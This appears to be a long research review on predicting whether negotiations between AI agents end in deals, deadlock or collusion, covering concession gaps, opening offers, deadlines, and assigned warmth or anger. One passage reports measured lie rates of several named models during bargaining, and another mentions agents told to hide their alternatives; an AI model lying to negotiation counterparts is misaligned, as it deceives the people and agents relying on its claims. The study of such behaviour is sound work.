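Style matching can predict outcomes only if it varies between negotiations. It varies from one pair of people to the next, but two copies of the same model may match closely from the first reply, whether the talks end in a deal, a deadlock or collusion. The copies start with the same habits of wording. Each also rereads the conversation before it writes, and language models tend to continue in the style of the text in front of them. If every negotiation had the same matching score, style matching would have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

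Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, measured how varied the language of such conversations is. They paired eight small open models in every combination and had each pair hold 30 conversations of ten turns under each of three instructions: to solve a puzzle together, to outwit an opponent in a negotiation, or just to chat. This made 5,760 conversations. Their score multiplies three quantities:

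$$\text{CORE} = \frac{H}{\log K} \times (1 - r)^{\alpha} \times (1 - s)^{\beta}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the conversation's themes, which is high when the messages are spread evenly over many themes, and $\log K$ is its maximum possible value. The variable $r$ is the share of word sequences that occur more than once, and $s$ is the average cosine similarity between consecutive messages. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the word frequencies and vocabulary growth in the dialogues. With $H/\log K = 0.8$, $r = 0.4$, $s = 0.5$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the score is $0.8 \times 0.36 \times 0.66$, or about 0.19.

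The agents alternate, so $s$ compares each reply with the message it answers and roughly measures mirroring. Theme entropy is not meaningful over only a few messages, so the full score is unsuitable for short openings.

Casual chats had an average score of 0.247, negotiations 0.155 and puzzles 0.163. Agents with a task repeated themselves more, as expected, since a task gives them less to talk about. But the scores for competition and cooperation were almost the same. An observer would therefore learn very little from repetitive language about whether two agents were working against each other or together, which a collusion monitor has to determine.

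The choice of models made far more difference. In the negotiations alone, the average for a pair ranged from 0.02 to 0.41 depending on the models. Pandey and colleagues did not record whether any negotiation ended in a deal, and their models are much weaker than those companies would use today, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, pooling different models could make results misleading. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* found that pairs of copies of one model tended to fail in different ways from pairs of agents from different vendors. In that setting, a similarity score could appear to predict the outcome just by revealing whether the two agents were the same model.

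To check whether two agents' messages are similar because the agents are responding to each other, one could pair an agent's messages with replies from a different negotiation between the same models, under the same instructions. Those replies were not written to that agent, so any similarity must come from the models' shared habits or from the task. Only similarity above that level in the real exchange could be a response to the other agent.

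## Deadlock: what opening offers and early concessions show

Chawla et al. and Heddaya et al. both found that when people haggle, the prices they mention predict the result better than their wording does. Offers also avoid some of the problems of measuring style in AI agents, because a price of 90 means the same whichever model writes it. But both studies left out failed negotiations, so they don't show whether early offers can predict deadlock.

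### The gap and how fast it closes

The most direct measure is the gap between the two sides' claims. If two parties are dividing something and claim shares $a_t$ and $b_t$ of it in round $t$, the gap is

$$G_t = a_t + b_t - 1$$

In a sale, it is the seller's asking price minus the buyer's offer. The claims are compatible once the gap is zero or less. Over the first $k$ rounds, the gap closes at an average rate of

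$$C_k = \frac{G_1 - G_k}{k - 1}$$

If it keeps closing at that rate, it reaches zero in round $k + G_k / C_k$.

Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, had two agents divide the width of a road between self-driving cars and human drivers. Both agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. In each of up to five rounds, each agent announced the share it claimed, explained it in a message, and recorded a private target. Neither could accept an offer, and the talks succeeded as soon as the two claims added up to 1 or less. If that never happened, each side got a share proportional to its traffic density. Every extra round cut the value of the result by 10%, so whenever the talks deadlocked, both sides would have done better to claim those same shares at the start.

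The researchers published two negotiations in full:

| Round | Success: cars' claim | Success: drivers' claim | Success: gap | Deadlock: cars' claim | Deadlock: drivers' claim | Deadlock: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.375 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 4 | | | | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
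| 5 | | | | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

In the successful negotiation, the joint claims were 1.10, 1.05 and 1.00, so the gap shrank by 0.05 a round. After two rounds the formula gives $2 + 0.05/0.05 = 3$, and the agents did agree in round three. In the deadlock, the joint claims stayed at 1.15 because the cars' agent lowered its claim by 0.05 each round while the drivers' agent raised its own by the same amount.

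An observer who tracked only the cars' agent would have wrongly expected a deal, because that agent conceded twice as fast as either agent in the successful negotiation. By the last round it claimed 0.65, less than the 0.78 it would get without a deal. The drivers' agent could have got 0.35 by claiming that amount, well above the 0.22 it would get without a deal, but it claimed 0.50.

The private targets distinguished the two cases earlier than the public claims did. In the first round, the targets added up to 1.05 in the successful negotiation and 1.25 in the deadlock, while the public claims differed much less. An outside monitor could not read such targets, though whoever runs both agents could.

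Two rounds are also too few to show the pattern of concessions. If the gap were halving each round instead of shrinking by a fixed amount, it would be 0.025 in round three and would never reach zero. A model trained to predict the next offer could replace the straight-line projection. Where agents can accept offers, the gap may also close in one step. In the folding-bike sale in Anthropic's market, the gap was still $10 when the buyer's agent accepted the seller's price.

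### What the other road negotiations suggest

Zhou and colleagues chose these two negotiations from 1,080 to illustrate contrasting outcomes, so they can't show how often the gap predicts the outcome correctly. The published averages suggest that gradual agreement was rare. In the half of the experiment where agents received background information about traffic, 364 negotiations succeeded and 176 failed. If each failure counts as five rounds, which fits the reported figures, the average lengths imply that at most 34 of the successes came after the first round. At least 84% of the negotiations still open after that round therefore ended in deadlock. A forecaster who ignored the size of the gap and predicted deadlock whenever the first claims were incompatible would have been right about five times in six.

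The agents' instructions helped predict the outcome even before the first claim. Negotiations succeeded 32% of the time when both agents were instructed to bargain aggressively, compared with 99% when both were instructed to seek a fair division. Aggressive agents did even worse when traffic densities were equal, agreeing in only 1 of 15 cases. A forecaster who knew the instructions would need to show that the opening claims improved the forecast further.

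In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) analysed the messages in what appear to be the same negotiations. They had Gemma label each message's attitude, using only that message and the one before it. They then looked for a pattern they call conflict escalation, in which one agent pressures or dismisses the other, which responds by raising its claim. This happened in all 330 failed negotiations but only 2.7% of successful ones.

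Escalation may be a weaker warning sign than it looks, because most of the successful negotiations probably ended in the first round, before either agent had an earlier claim to raise. The researchers also counted escalation anywhere in a negotiation, including the last round. A fair test would take only negotiations still open after round two and check whether escalation by then predicted how they ended.

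After an agent applied pressure, the tone of the replies was fairly similar whether the negotiation succeeded or failed. But agents more often lowered their claims in the successful negotiations and raised them in the failed ones, so for these agents, changes in claims were more informative than tone.

### Opening offers

A first offer might predict the outcome before either agent concedes. The clearest evidence on openings between AI agents comes from Cosentino and colleagues, whose agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, delivery date and warranty. The researchers gave each agent random weights for how much it valued each term. In some conditions, one or both agents also received a ranked summary of the other's preferences. Each condition had 100 negotiations between agents running on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba.

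In 123 sedan deals, pooled across conditions, the final price closely followed the first price proposed but was only weakly related to how much either agent cared about price. The agents often identified the other side's priorities correctly and early in their written reasoning, but they didn't reliably use that knowledge to trade concessions. When only the seller's agent knew the buyer's preferences, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse.

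The link between first and final prices shows little about deadlock, since failed negotiations have no final price. The researchers also didn't set the first prices, so some other feature of a negotiation may have influenced both prices. A seller therefore can't conclude that a higher first price would raise the final one. An extreme opening could improve the terms of the deals that close while causing more talks to fail, and an analysis of completed deals would show only the improvement.

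A complete opening offer may also come fairly late. In their instructions, Cosentino and colleagues encouraged agents to discuss their preferences for the first five turns and to propose a full deal from the sixth. A forecaster limited to the first three messages might see a price but no position on most of the other terms.

### How often AI agents miss possible deals

Between 12% and 22% of the car negotiations in the main experiment ended without a deal. Nearly any contract within both sides' permitted ranges was better for each of them than walking away, so these were missed agreements. The rate was highest when only the seller's agent had information about the other side, but that may be due to chance. The pattern didn't recur with a second model, DeepSeek-R1, and what appears to be the same uninformed condition had a failure rate of 13% in one experiment and 5% in another.

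Other experiments found much lower rates of deadlock. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models against a scripted counterpart. Twelve closed between 95% and 99.9% of the possible deals, while GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, closed 52%. Only one model made a deal when none was possible, and it did so once in 600 negotiations.

TERMS-Bench also included programs that moved a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer, leaving $(1-\alpha)^n$ of the original distance after $n$ offers. After ten offers, about 90% of the distance remains at 1% per offer, and about 3% at 30%. Yet the 1% program reached 92.2% of possible deals, the 10% program 94.5%, and the 30% program 99.9%. Slow concession by one side was therefore a weak sign of deadlock, probably because the scripted counterpart kept moving towards the agent. The rules also barred both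 sides from retracting concessions, which ruled out the kind of deadlock seen in the road negotiation.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* compared its supply-chain agents with a game-theoretic benchmark. Fully rational agents in the same position would always agree within two rounds, and would take 1.25 rounds on average. The language models averaged 2.98 rounds, and 24 of the 2,160 negotiations in the main experiment ended without agreement. Nearly all of these failures involved the weakest group of models. The strongest models took the longest, at 3.25 rounds on average, but always reached agreement.

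Passing the second round without a deal was therefore only a weak sign of deadlock. Given the average length and the ten-round limit, more than 260 of these negotiations must have gone past round two, and at most 24 of those, or about 9%, failed. In the road experiment, at least 84% of the negotiations still open after round one failed. An alarm for talks still open after a round or two would work well in the road experiment but mostly raise false alarms in the other negotiations.

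A high agreement rate can also hide bad deals. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest supply-chain models accepted a contract that lost money for one side. Some of those talks should have ended without that deal, even though a contract profitable for both sides was possible.

Missed agreements were far more common in a game that required three parties to agree. In Ali (2026), *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, one representative asked for a plan, a second chose a single plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. If anyone voted no, each group received a fallback payoff. The same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played all three roles and was told in each to maximise its own group's payoff.

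In one game, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group's representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer, who represented the first group, instead put a plan worth 77, 33 and 71 to the vote, and the second group's representative vetoed it. Another available plan, worth 57, 47 and 50, would have given the proposer's group more than the requested plan and every group more than the fallback.

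Ali ran 60 such games, each with two copies of the proposer. Both copies saw all the payoffs and a reminder that the plan needed three votes, but only one saw how many groups would gain from each plan. A plan that benefited everyone passed in 6 of 60 games without these counts and in 31 of 60 with them. This is a large improvement, but picking at random would also have put such a plan to the vote about half the time, because two of the four plans benefited everyone.

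The opening message couldn't have predicted whether the talks would succeed, because in all 60 games the representative at risk of losing asked for a plan that would help everyone. The proposer's choice of plan predicted the result perfectly, but by then only the vote remained. All 37 offers that helped everyone passed, and all 83 that would have hurt one group were vetoed.

Changing the voting rule can also replace deadlock with agreements that harm one group. In earlier games with GPT-4.1 where the groups' interests conflicted, only 2 of 24 offers passed under a unanimity rule, both of which benefited everyone. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 passed, and each made one group worse off. A forecaster trained only to predict deadlock would classify those 15 as successes.

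### Why private information makes some failures unavoidable

In several of these experiments a deal was always possible, and better bargaining could have found it. When each side's limit is private, some possible deals will fail even if both sides bargain as well as they can. Suppose a seller needs at least 80 for a machine, and knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120. The seller names one final price $p$. The chance of a sale is $(120-p)/40$, so the seller's expected gain is

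$$(p - 80) \times \frac{120 - p}{40}$$

This is highest at $p = 100$. Half of all possible buyers will refuse that price, although nearly all of them would have paid more than the seller's minimum. If the seller asked for 81 instead, almost every buyer would accept, but the seller would gain only 1 from each sale.

Negotiating back and forth doesn't remove the problem. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every beneficial deal under fairly general conditions: each side knows only its own limit, a deal may or may not be possible, both sides are free to walk away, and nobody outside subsidises the trade. Sellers gain by overstating their minimum and buyers by understating their maximum. A procedure that stopped this would have to reward honesty, and the gains from trade aren't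 large enough to pay for the rewards.

In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's limits are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The procedure that creates the most value on average then produces a deal only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25. It misses about 44% of the deals that would benefit both sides, but the missed deals are the least valuable ones, so only about 16% of the potential gain is lost.

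The opening exchange may therefore not be enough to predict whether a negotiation will deadlock. Two negotiations can begin with identical offers and end differently because the agents' limits differ. A large gap between early offers might come from two agents bluffing about limits that overlap comfortably, or from two honest agents whose limits don't overlap.

The theorem doesn't explain every failure to agree. In the supply-chain game, a profitable contract existed whatever the buyer's private information was, so the benchmark predicts agreement every time. The theorem also doesn't limit how often AI agents can agree, because it assumes that both sides pursue their own interests. An agent that reveals its limit or concedes too easily may close every possible deal, but on worse terms for its user.

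### Deadlines

How fast a gap needs to close depends on how much time is left. If the talks end after round $T$, the gap must close at an average rate of at least

$$\frac{G_k}{T - k}$$

from round $k$ onwards. After two rounds of the successful road negotiation, the required rate was about 0.017 a round, and the agents were closing the gap at 0.05. In the deadlock the required rate was 0.05, and the gap wasn't closing at all. If the deadlocked agents had had another 50 rounds, they would have needed only 0.003 a round, and two rounds without progress would have meant little.

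Agents may also plan to make most of their concessions late. Suppose an agent will have moved a fraction $(t/T)^b$ of the way to its limit by round $t$ of $T$. With $b = 1$, it concedes steadily and has moved 20% of the way after two of ten rounds. With $b = 4$, it has moved only 0.16% by then, but it still reaches its limit in round ten. According to research cited in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), people often behave more like the agent with $b = 4$, and their agreements cluster near deadlines.

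Their own experiment suggests that AI agents often fail to adapt to a time limit when they can't see how much time is left. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model used in ChatGPT, negotiated a job offer with several terms. They had four, five or six minutes, and each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute. When the agents learned the time limit only at the start, 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) ended in a deal. When every message also showed the time remaining, 97 of 300 did (32%).

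The task wasn't too hard for the agents. When the limit was a number of messages instead of a length of time, between 98% and 100% of pairs agreed, including 99% of those with only five messages. With a time limit, pairs who knew only the starting limit exchanged more than five messages on average, yet almost all failed to agree.

This did not show in the first offers, whose combined value to the two sides averaged 20,088 points when agents knew only the starting limit and 20,046 when they could see the time remaining. Later offers were also about equally generous, but the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher when agents could see the time remaining. A forecaster would therefore need to know the form of the deadline, and what the agents can see of it, to interpret an opening.

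The size of this effect probably won't carry over to other models. Sehgal and colleagues found that adaptation to real time varied between models and depended on how the system presented the deadline. In some cases a general warning that time was short worked better than a countdown in seconds.

An agent's instructions can also change how it values delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* told its agents how much each extra round would reduce the value of a deal. The talks averaged 3.39 rounds when each round reduced the value by 10% for both sides, and 2.63 when it reduced the value by 60% for the buyer. A slow start might therefore reflect instructions that put a low penalty on delay, rather than a wide gap between the sides.

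### Recognising a deadlock that has already begun

A rule can also detect that talks are already stuck, for example by raising an alarm whenever the gap has stayed the same for three rounds. This rule would have caught the road deadlock in round three, with two rounds left for someone to intervene. But the alarm would come only after progress had stopped, and in a longer negotiation the agents might still recover by themselves.

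Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, built a detector for a more specific kind of deadlock. A group of AI agents tried to arrange a sales meeting with a simulated executive. Unless the agents had already won the meeting, the executive would demand by the third message that they follow a link to a non-disclosure agreement, which their rules forbade. The detector fired when the executive's reply contained the link and the agents' previous message had not repeated it. It used no language model and did not estimate how likely the talks were to fail.

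The detector worked early because the researchers had scripted the executive to make the demand early. The code also contained three rules based on apologies and the density of technical terms, but none fired in the study. The researchers describe no rule that compares offers, so the detector wasn't designed to notice two agents stuck on a price. Another common failure was the "polite loop", in which the agents keep rewording an approach that the other side keeps rejecting. A separate loop detector stopped the runs that got stuck this way.

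Recognising the deadlock was still useful because it let the system respond. In five runs, language models tried to steer the talks out of deadlock without a reset, and all five failed. In five others, the system reset the talks by erasing the agents' record of the conversation and sent a fixed message, and all five won the meeting. The researchers had written that message to satisfy the executive's known acceptance rules, so the result is weak evidence about how to persuade a real counterpart. To predict this deadlock, a system would have had to anticipate the executive's demand from the earlier messages.

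## Warmth, dominance and anger: which human findings hold between AI agents

In the road experiment, agents told to bargain aggressively agreed far less often than agents told to seek a fair division. An outside observer usually can't read an agent's instructions, but might guess them from the tone of its first messages. Psychologists have studied for decades how warmth, dominance and emotion affect negotiations between people. Their findings are a natural place to look for early signals, but may not hold when both negotiators are language models.

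### The MIT competition

Vaccaro and colleagues tested warmth and dominance on a large scale in the MIT competition, for which people from over 40 countries wrote the agents' instructions. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the agents differed only in their instructions. The organisers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0.2. Agents in pilot tests had followed their instructions more faithfully at that low setting.

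The organisers put the competition at about 120,000 negotiations, while MIT Sloan (2026), announcing the version in the journal *PNAS*, gives over 180,000. The larger figure seems to include a preliminary round. The exact number of transcripts is 180,098, which is what results if 254 agents each met every other agent in both roles on one task, and 197 agents did the same on three tasks in the main round:

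$$254 \times 253 + 3 \times 197 \times 196 = 180{,}098$$

Some tasks involved haggling over the price of one item, such as a used table. Others involved several terms that the two sides valued differently, so both could gain by trading concessions. An agent that failed to reach a deal scored nothing in the first kind of task and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the second. The organisers also measured the joint value of each deal, the number of messages, and how the other agent rated the experience on a questionnaire designed for people.

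The researchers rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance and compared the ratings with the results. Warm agents reached more deals but claimed less in each one, while dominant agents claimed more when they reached a deal. Overall, warmth was associated with better results on all the main measures, including value claimed. This is possible because value claimed also counts negotiations that fail. For example, a warm agent that closes 90% of its negotiations and gains 40 from each deal averages 36 per negotiation, while a dominant agent that closes 60% and gains 55 averages 33.

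One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Another, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to put rapport first and behave like a therapist. It reached deals, claimed value and left a good impression.

Therapist 2.0 was warm, but its instructions also told it to hide its alternatives, use whatever it learned by listening to get the most out of the deal, and make an extreme first offer whatever the other side had proposed. Its opening would therefore look promising on a measure of tone but alarming on a measure of the gap between offers. Friendly people can make tough offers in human negotiations too, but anyone could give an AI agent this combination by copying a set of instructions.

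The overall winner, "NegoMate", is hard to identify from tone for a different reason. Following its instructions, it analysed its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating and kept this analysis hidden, so its messages leave out much of what set it apart.

In the transcripts, agents instructed to be warm used more positive language, thanks and questions, which were associated with more deals, more value and better ratings from the other agent. Agents instructed to be dominant tended to have longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended in impasse.

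These results are weak evidence about early signals, because the researchers rated warmth from the agents' instructions and measured wording over whole transcripts. An agent may say thank you because the two sides have just agreed. Stalled talks may last longer because they are stalled, and nobody knows after three messages how long a conversation will be.

Questions look more promising, since an agent can ask them before anything is settled, and both Heddaya and colleagues and Di Stasi and Quoidbach linked them to better results for people. However, those human results are about the terms of a deal, while the competition's result is partly about whether the agents reached one, so asking questions could improve the price without preventing deadlock.

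### What a re-analysis of the first turns would need

The researchers promised to publish all the transcripts once a journal accepted the paper, so someone could test whether early wording predicts impasse. The simplest test would exclude negotiations that ended by the time each agent had sent two messages, then count the thanks, questions and positive words in those messages for the rest. A model would use these counts to predict which of the remaining negotiations failed.

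The main difficulty is that the same agents appear repeatedly. In the main round, each agent seems to have had 1,176 negotiations. A model trained on a random selection of transcripts could learn to associate Therapist 2.0's phrasing with how often that agent closed deals. It would then score well on the remaining transcripts without finding any signal that predicts outcomes for unfamiliar agents.

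A fairer test would set aside, say, 40 of the 197 agents, train the model only on negotiations between the other 157, and test it on negotiations between the 40. That would still leave 4,680 test cases across the three tasks. The researcher could also leave one task out of training, since agents may have more reason to ask questions when there are several terms to trade. The forecast should then have to beat one based only on the task and the opening offers, for the reasons given in the studies of human haggling.

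Even then, the evidence would be weaker than one might expect from the number of transcripts, because the main round used only 197 sets of instructions, all run on one model. If a few common phrases in those instructions produced both polite openings and a willingness to concede, politeness would look like a general sign of that willingness when it mostly reflected those phrases.

### Agents with assigned emotions

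The competition also can't isolate the effect of warmth, because people who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other ways. Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Deal Me Maybe*. They assigned each buyer's and seller's agent one of six conditions: anger, fear, sadness, surprise, happiness or no emotion. They tested all 36 combinations on 350 consumer products with two budgets and five models, and repeated each negotiation three times. Both agents in a negotiation always ran on the same model.

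The researchers assigned an emotion by adding its name to the agent's standing instructions, along with a sentence of advice and an order to show the emotion throughout. The advice for happiness, for example, was to stay cooperative while aiming for strong margins. Each negotiation ended when the buyer accepted or rejected a deal, or when the turns ran out. The researchers call only running out of turns a deadlock, but a rejection also counts as one in the broader sense used elsewhere in this subject.

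| Buyer's emotion | Deal | Buyer rejected | Turns ran out | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.39% | 87.19% | 12.42% | 6.1 |
| Fear | 3.52% | 54.91% | 41.57% | 13.9 |
| Sadness | 6.35% | 59.12% | 34.53% | 11.8 |
| Surprise | 13.09% | 55.73% | 31.18% | 12.7 |
| None | 15.33% | 56.94% | 27.73% | 10.6 |
| Happiness | 28.91% | 30.27% | 40.82% | 13.6 |

The deal rates look very low partly because half of the negotiations couldn't succeed. In that half, the buyer's budget was 80% of what the product had cost the seller, so refusing was correct. In the other half, the budget was 20% above the retail price, so a deal was possible. Even if every deal came from that half, happy buyers closed only 58% of the possible deals, buyers with no emotion 31%, and angry buyers less than 1%.

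Happy buyers instead gave up too rarely, rejecting only 30% of their negotiations although 50% were hopeless. Agreements that broke either side's limit were rare, so many of the hopeless talks must have continued until the turns ran out. When these agents opened in a friendly way, a deal was more likely, but a failure would take a long time to become obvious.

A forecaster that knew only the buyer's emotion, and ranked the negotiations by the deal rates in the table, would distinguish deals from failures with an AUROC of about 0.76. That is a fairly strong signal, but it depends on an equal mix of six emotions. Companies have little reason to deploy angry or fearful purchasing agents, and if every agent has the same pleasant instructions, the forecaster would have no basis for ranking the negotiations.

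The forecaster would also have to recognise the emotion from the text. When seven human readers compared the emotions they perceived with the assigned ones, the two matched 72% to 86% of the time. Recognising the emotion may be harder at the start, because the buyer's first message came from a separate prompt that told it to begin naturally. If the anger appeared only in the second message, there might be little time left to act on it, since negotiations with an angry buyer lasted only 3.3 turns on average with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

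These short failures also conflict with the pattern in the MIT competition, where long conversations more often ended in impasse. Here, angry buyers had the shortest negotiations and made the fewest deals, while happy buyers had some of the longest negotiations and made the most deals. Length can't be a general sign of deadlock if failed negotiations tend to be short when one side refuses and long when the two sides reach a stalemate.

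### How anger affected concessions

Sellers lowered their price by an average of 12.7% of the retail price per round when the buyer was angry, compared with 4.5% when the buyer was happy. Anyone judging by the sellers' prices alone would have wrongly expected the angry buyers to get a bargain. One agent's quick concessions were similarly misleading in the road deadlock, where the talks still failed.

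The averages may exaggerate how much the buyers' anger softened the sellers. Negotiations with angry buyers ended early, so their average covers mostly the first few rounds. If sellers make their biggest concessions first, a short negotiation will show faster concessions than a long one even when the sellers behave identically. Comparing only the first two rounds of every negotiation would avoid this.

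Luca and colleagues draw on human research that distinguishes how an emotion can change the decisions of the person who has it from how showing it can influence the other side. They based their instructions on a theory by the psychologist Gerben Van Kleef, in which people treat a negotiator's visible emotion as information. For example, a seller might take a buyer's anger as a sign that the price is close to the buyer's limit, and concede.

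Both effects may have been present in the AI negotiations, but they worked against each other. The sellers made concessions, perhaps because the anger persuaded them, and the buyers refused anyway. A person might calm down after getting a better offer, but these agents were instructed to stay angry for the whole conversation. The experiment had no human bargainers, so it can't show whether angry people would have lost as many deals under the same rules.

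Some of the advice also seemed better suited to a seller than a buyer. Angry agents had instructions to resist aggressive requests for discounts and to reinforce the product's value. But when the researchers removed the advice and left only the name of the emotion, angry buyers still almost never reached a deal, so the word "anger" alone seems to have been enough to cause this.

The seller's emotion mattered less, with deal rates ranging from 6% for angry sellers to 18% for surprised ones. Luca and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the buyer's and seller's influence to the rules, which let the buyer decide whether to accept, reject or continue. If they are right, the tone of the agent that can end the talks would be the more useful signal, at least in lopsided negotiations like these. A forecaster needs to know the agents' roles here too, as with the voices in Curhan and Pentland's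 job negotiation.

### People and AI agents in identical games

Unlike those two experiments, Qian and colleagues' study compared AI agents directly with people. It used a game in which three players traded coloured chips. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value, between $0.10 and $1.00, for each of the other colours. If one player valued a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90, the first could sell it to the second for one green chip and both would gain. Each player had three turns to propose a trade, which the other two could accept or decline.

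In all, 216 people played 144 of these games, and each received the gains from one of their two games in cash. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to agents running on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to "Bayesian" agents, purpose-built programs without a language model. A Bayesian agent kept a list of the values the other players might have, with a probability for each. It proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. After each acceptance or refusal, it removed the values that didn't fit and adjusted the remaining probabilities.

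Players traded only with others of their own kind. In the version with three colours, people captured an average of 59% of the largest possible joint gain, and the better language-model agents captured 62%. Across all versions, the Bayesian agents captured between 74% and 80%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro captured between 42% and 45%.

People and GPT-4o did about equally well but traded differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. Other copies of the model usually accepted. These early trades used up chips that the agents could have exchanged on better terms later.

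The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave, and the other agents often refused their offers, yet the Bayesian agents' groups ended with the largest gains. In this game, repeated early refusals were compatible with the best results, and an agent whose offers were readily accepted could have been giving away too much. A forecaster that had learned from people what a normal opening looks like might misread both kinds of agent.

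The similar totals for people and GPT-4o don't help a forecaster, who needs to know how the opening relates to the result. Two groups can have the same average result even when the same opening predicts success in one and failure in the other. The players also couldn't write to each other, so the study provides no evidence about warmth or anger. A refused proposal didn't end the game, so the study's relevance to deadlock is limited to how offers and refusals should be interpreted.

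The generous style may be fairly common among language models. *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems acting as suppliers and retailers bargained much as people do but were more willing to close deals. If this holds widely, AI agents will fail to reach agreement less often than people do, and bad agreements may be the bigger worry.

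Newer models don't all behave alike, however. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a job negotiation with several terms to 23 pairs of business students and to pairs of copies of the same model, and scored each pair's joint gain on a normalised scale. The students averaged 0.874. GPT-5's average was significantly higher, at 0.960, while the averages for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.800) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.754) were significantly lower. When the researchers added software that prompted the models to track the other side's interests and plan ahead, none of them did significantly worse than the students.

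Whether AI agents find good trades as well as people do depends on the model and on the software around it. Zhu and colleagues' results are weaker evidence of how often models deadlock, because they chose their 13 models from 326 partly for the ability to complete an agreement in this same negotiation. In a separate exercise, business students haggled with AI agents over a property, and 92% of sessions ended in a deal.

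The models' measured lie rates also differed, at about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and single digits or low double digits for xAI's models. An early claim such as "this is the most I can pay" may therefore be more informative from some models than from others, and a forecaster that didn't know which model made the claim would have to average over them.

### Reasons for and against transfer

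There is some reason to expect human findings to carry over to AI agents. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which presumably includes plenty of bargaining, so they may respond to friendliness or hostility roughly as people do. The broad result about warmth fits this view. So does the consistency of the emotion experiment, in which angry buyers had the lowest deal rates and happy buyers the highest in all five models, from four developers.

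But an agent's tone comes from its instructions. While excitement in a human voice may reveal how badly the speaker wants a deal, an agent's cheerful opening may show only that someone asked for a cheerful agent. The user could have asked for the same tone with a low or high limit, or with a generous or greedy strategy.

This could help forecasting in one way. A person may start out tense and relax later, which is one reason thin slices from the start of an encounter can be less accurate. An agent instructed to stay angry will probably be as angry in message ten as in message two, so a short sample could reveal more about it. Tone would be a useful signal as long as users who choose a certain tone also tend to choose a certain strategy, but it would stop being useful once users learned to write instructions like those of Therapist 2.0.

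People also differ in the instructions they write, so variation between human negotiators may survive when agents take over. Qian and colleagues cite an experimental marketplace, by Imas and colleagues, in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The outcomes varied more than in negotiations between people. A forecaster therefore has differences to detect, although the experiment doesn't show that they are visible in the opening.

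Both sides usually ran on the same model, which is a bigger problem for the results on warmth and anger. In the MIT competition, GPT-4o-mini generated every warm message and was the only model to receive one. Warmth may make AI agents in general more likely to agree, or this model may be unusually receptive to its own kind of politeness. The emotion experiment repeated its comparisons with five models but never paired different models, so it can't settle this either. One could give the same warm and cold instructions to several models and pair every model with every other. If warmth also improved deal rates in the mixed pairs, the finding would be much more useful to a marketplace where agents come from different developers.

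MIT Sloan notes that AI agents may comply with requests that a person would probably recognise as inappropriate, so some tactics have no human equivalent.

It is also unclear how much small changes in wording alter an agent's behaviour. In the experiment by Sehgal and colleagues, the way the system presented a deadline affected how well agents adapted to it, but in the chip game, the refined prompts made little difference to how much the language models gained.

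The two versions of the emotion experiment allow a rough check on whether the prompt wording affected the results. Happy buyers and sellers with no emotion reached a deal 33% of the time with the extra advice and 37% without it. But the deal rate also changed when neither agent had an emotion, from 16.4% to 18.7%, although the researchers describe no difference between the two sets of prompts in that case. Differences of a few percentage points can't be attributed to the wording, but the collapse in deals with angry buyers is far too large to dismiss as the same kind of variation.

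## Predicting an unfamiliar agent's next move

The experiments on warmth and anger sorted agents by their instructions, which the other side normally can't see. A bargainer facing an unfamiliar agent sees only its offers and messages, and perhaps records of its earlier negotiations. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well this information predicts an agent's next move. The study comes closest to forecasting from a short sample of AI bargaining, though it doesn't forecast how negotiations end.

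### Two games and two predictions

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) introduced the framework for both games. In the bargaining game, two agents divide a sum of money. One proposes a split and attaches a message, and the other accepts the split or makes a counteroffer. Delay can reduce what the money is worth to each agent, and if time runs out, both get nothing. Any split is better than nothing, so every deadlock in this game is a missed agreement.

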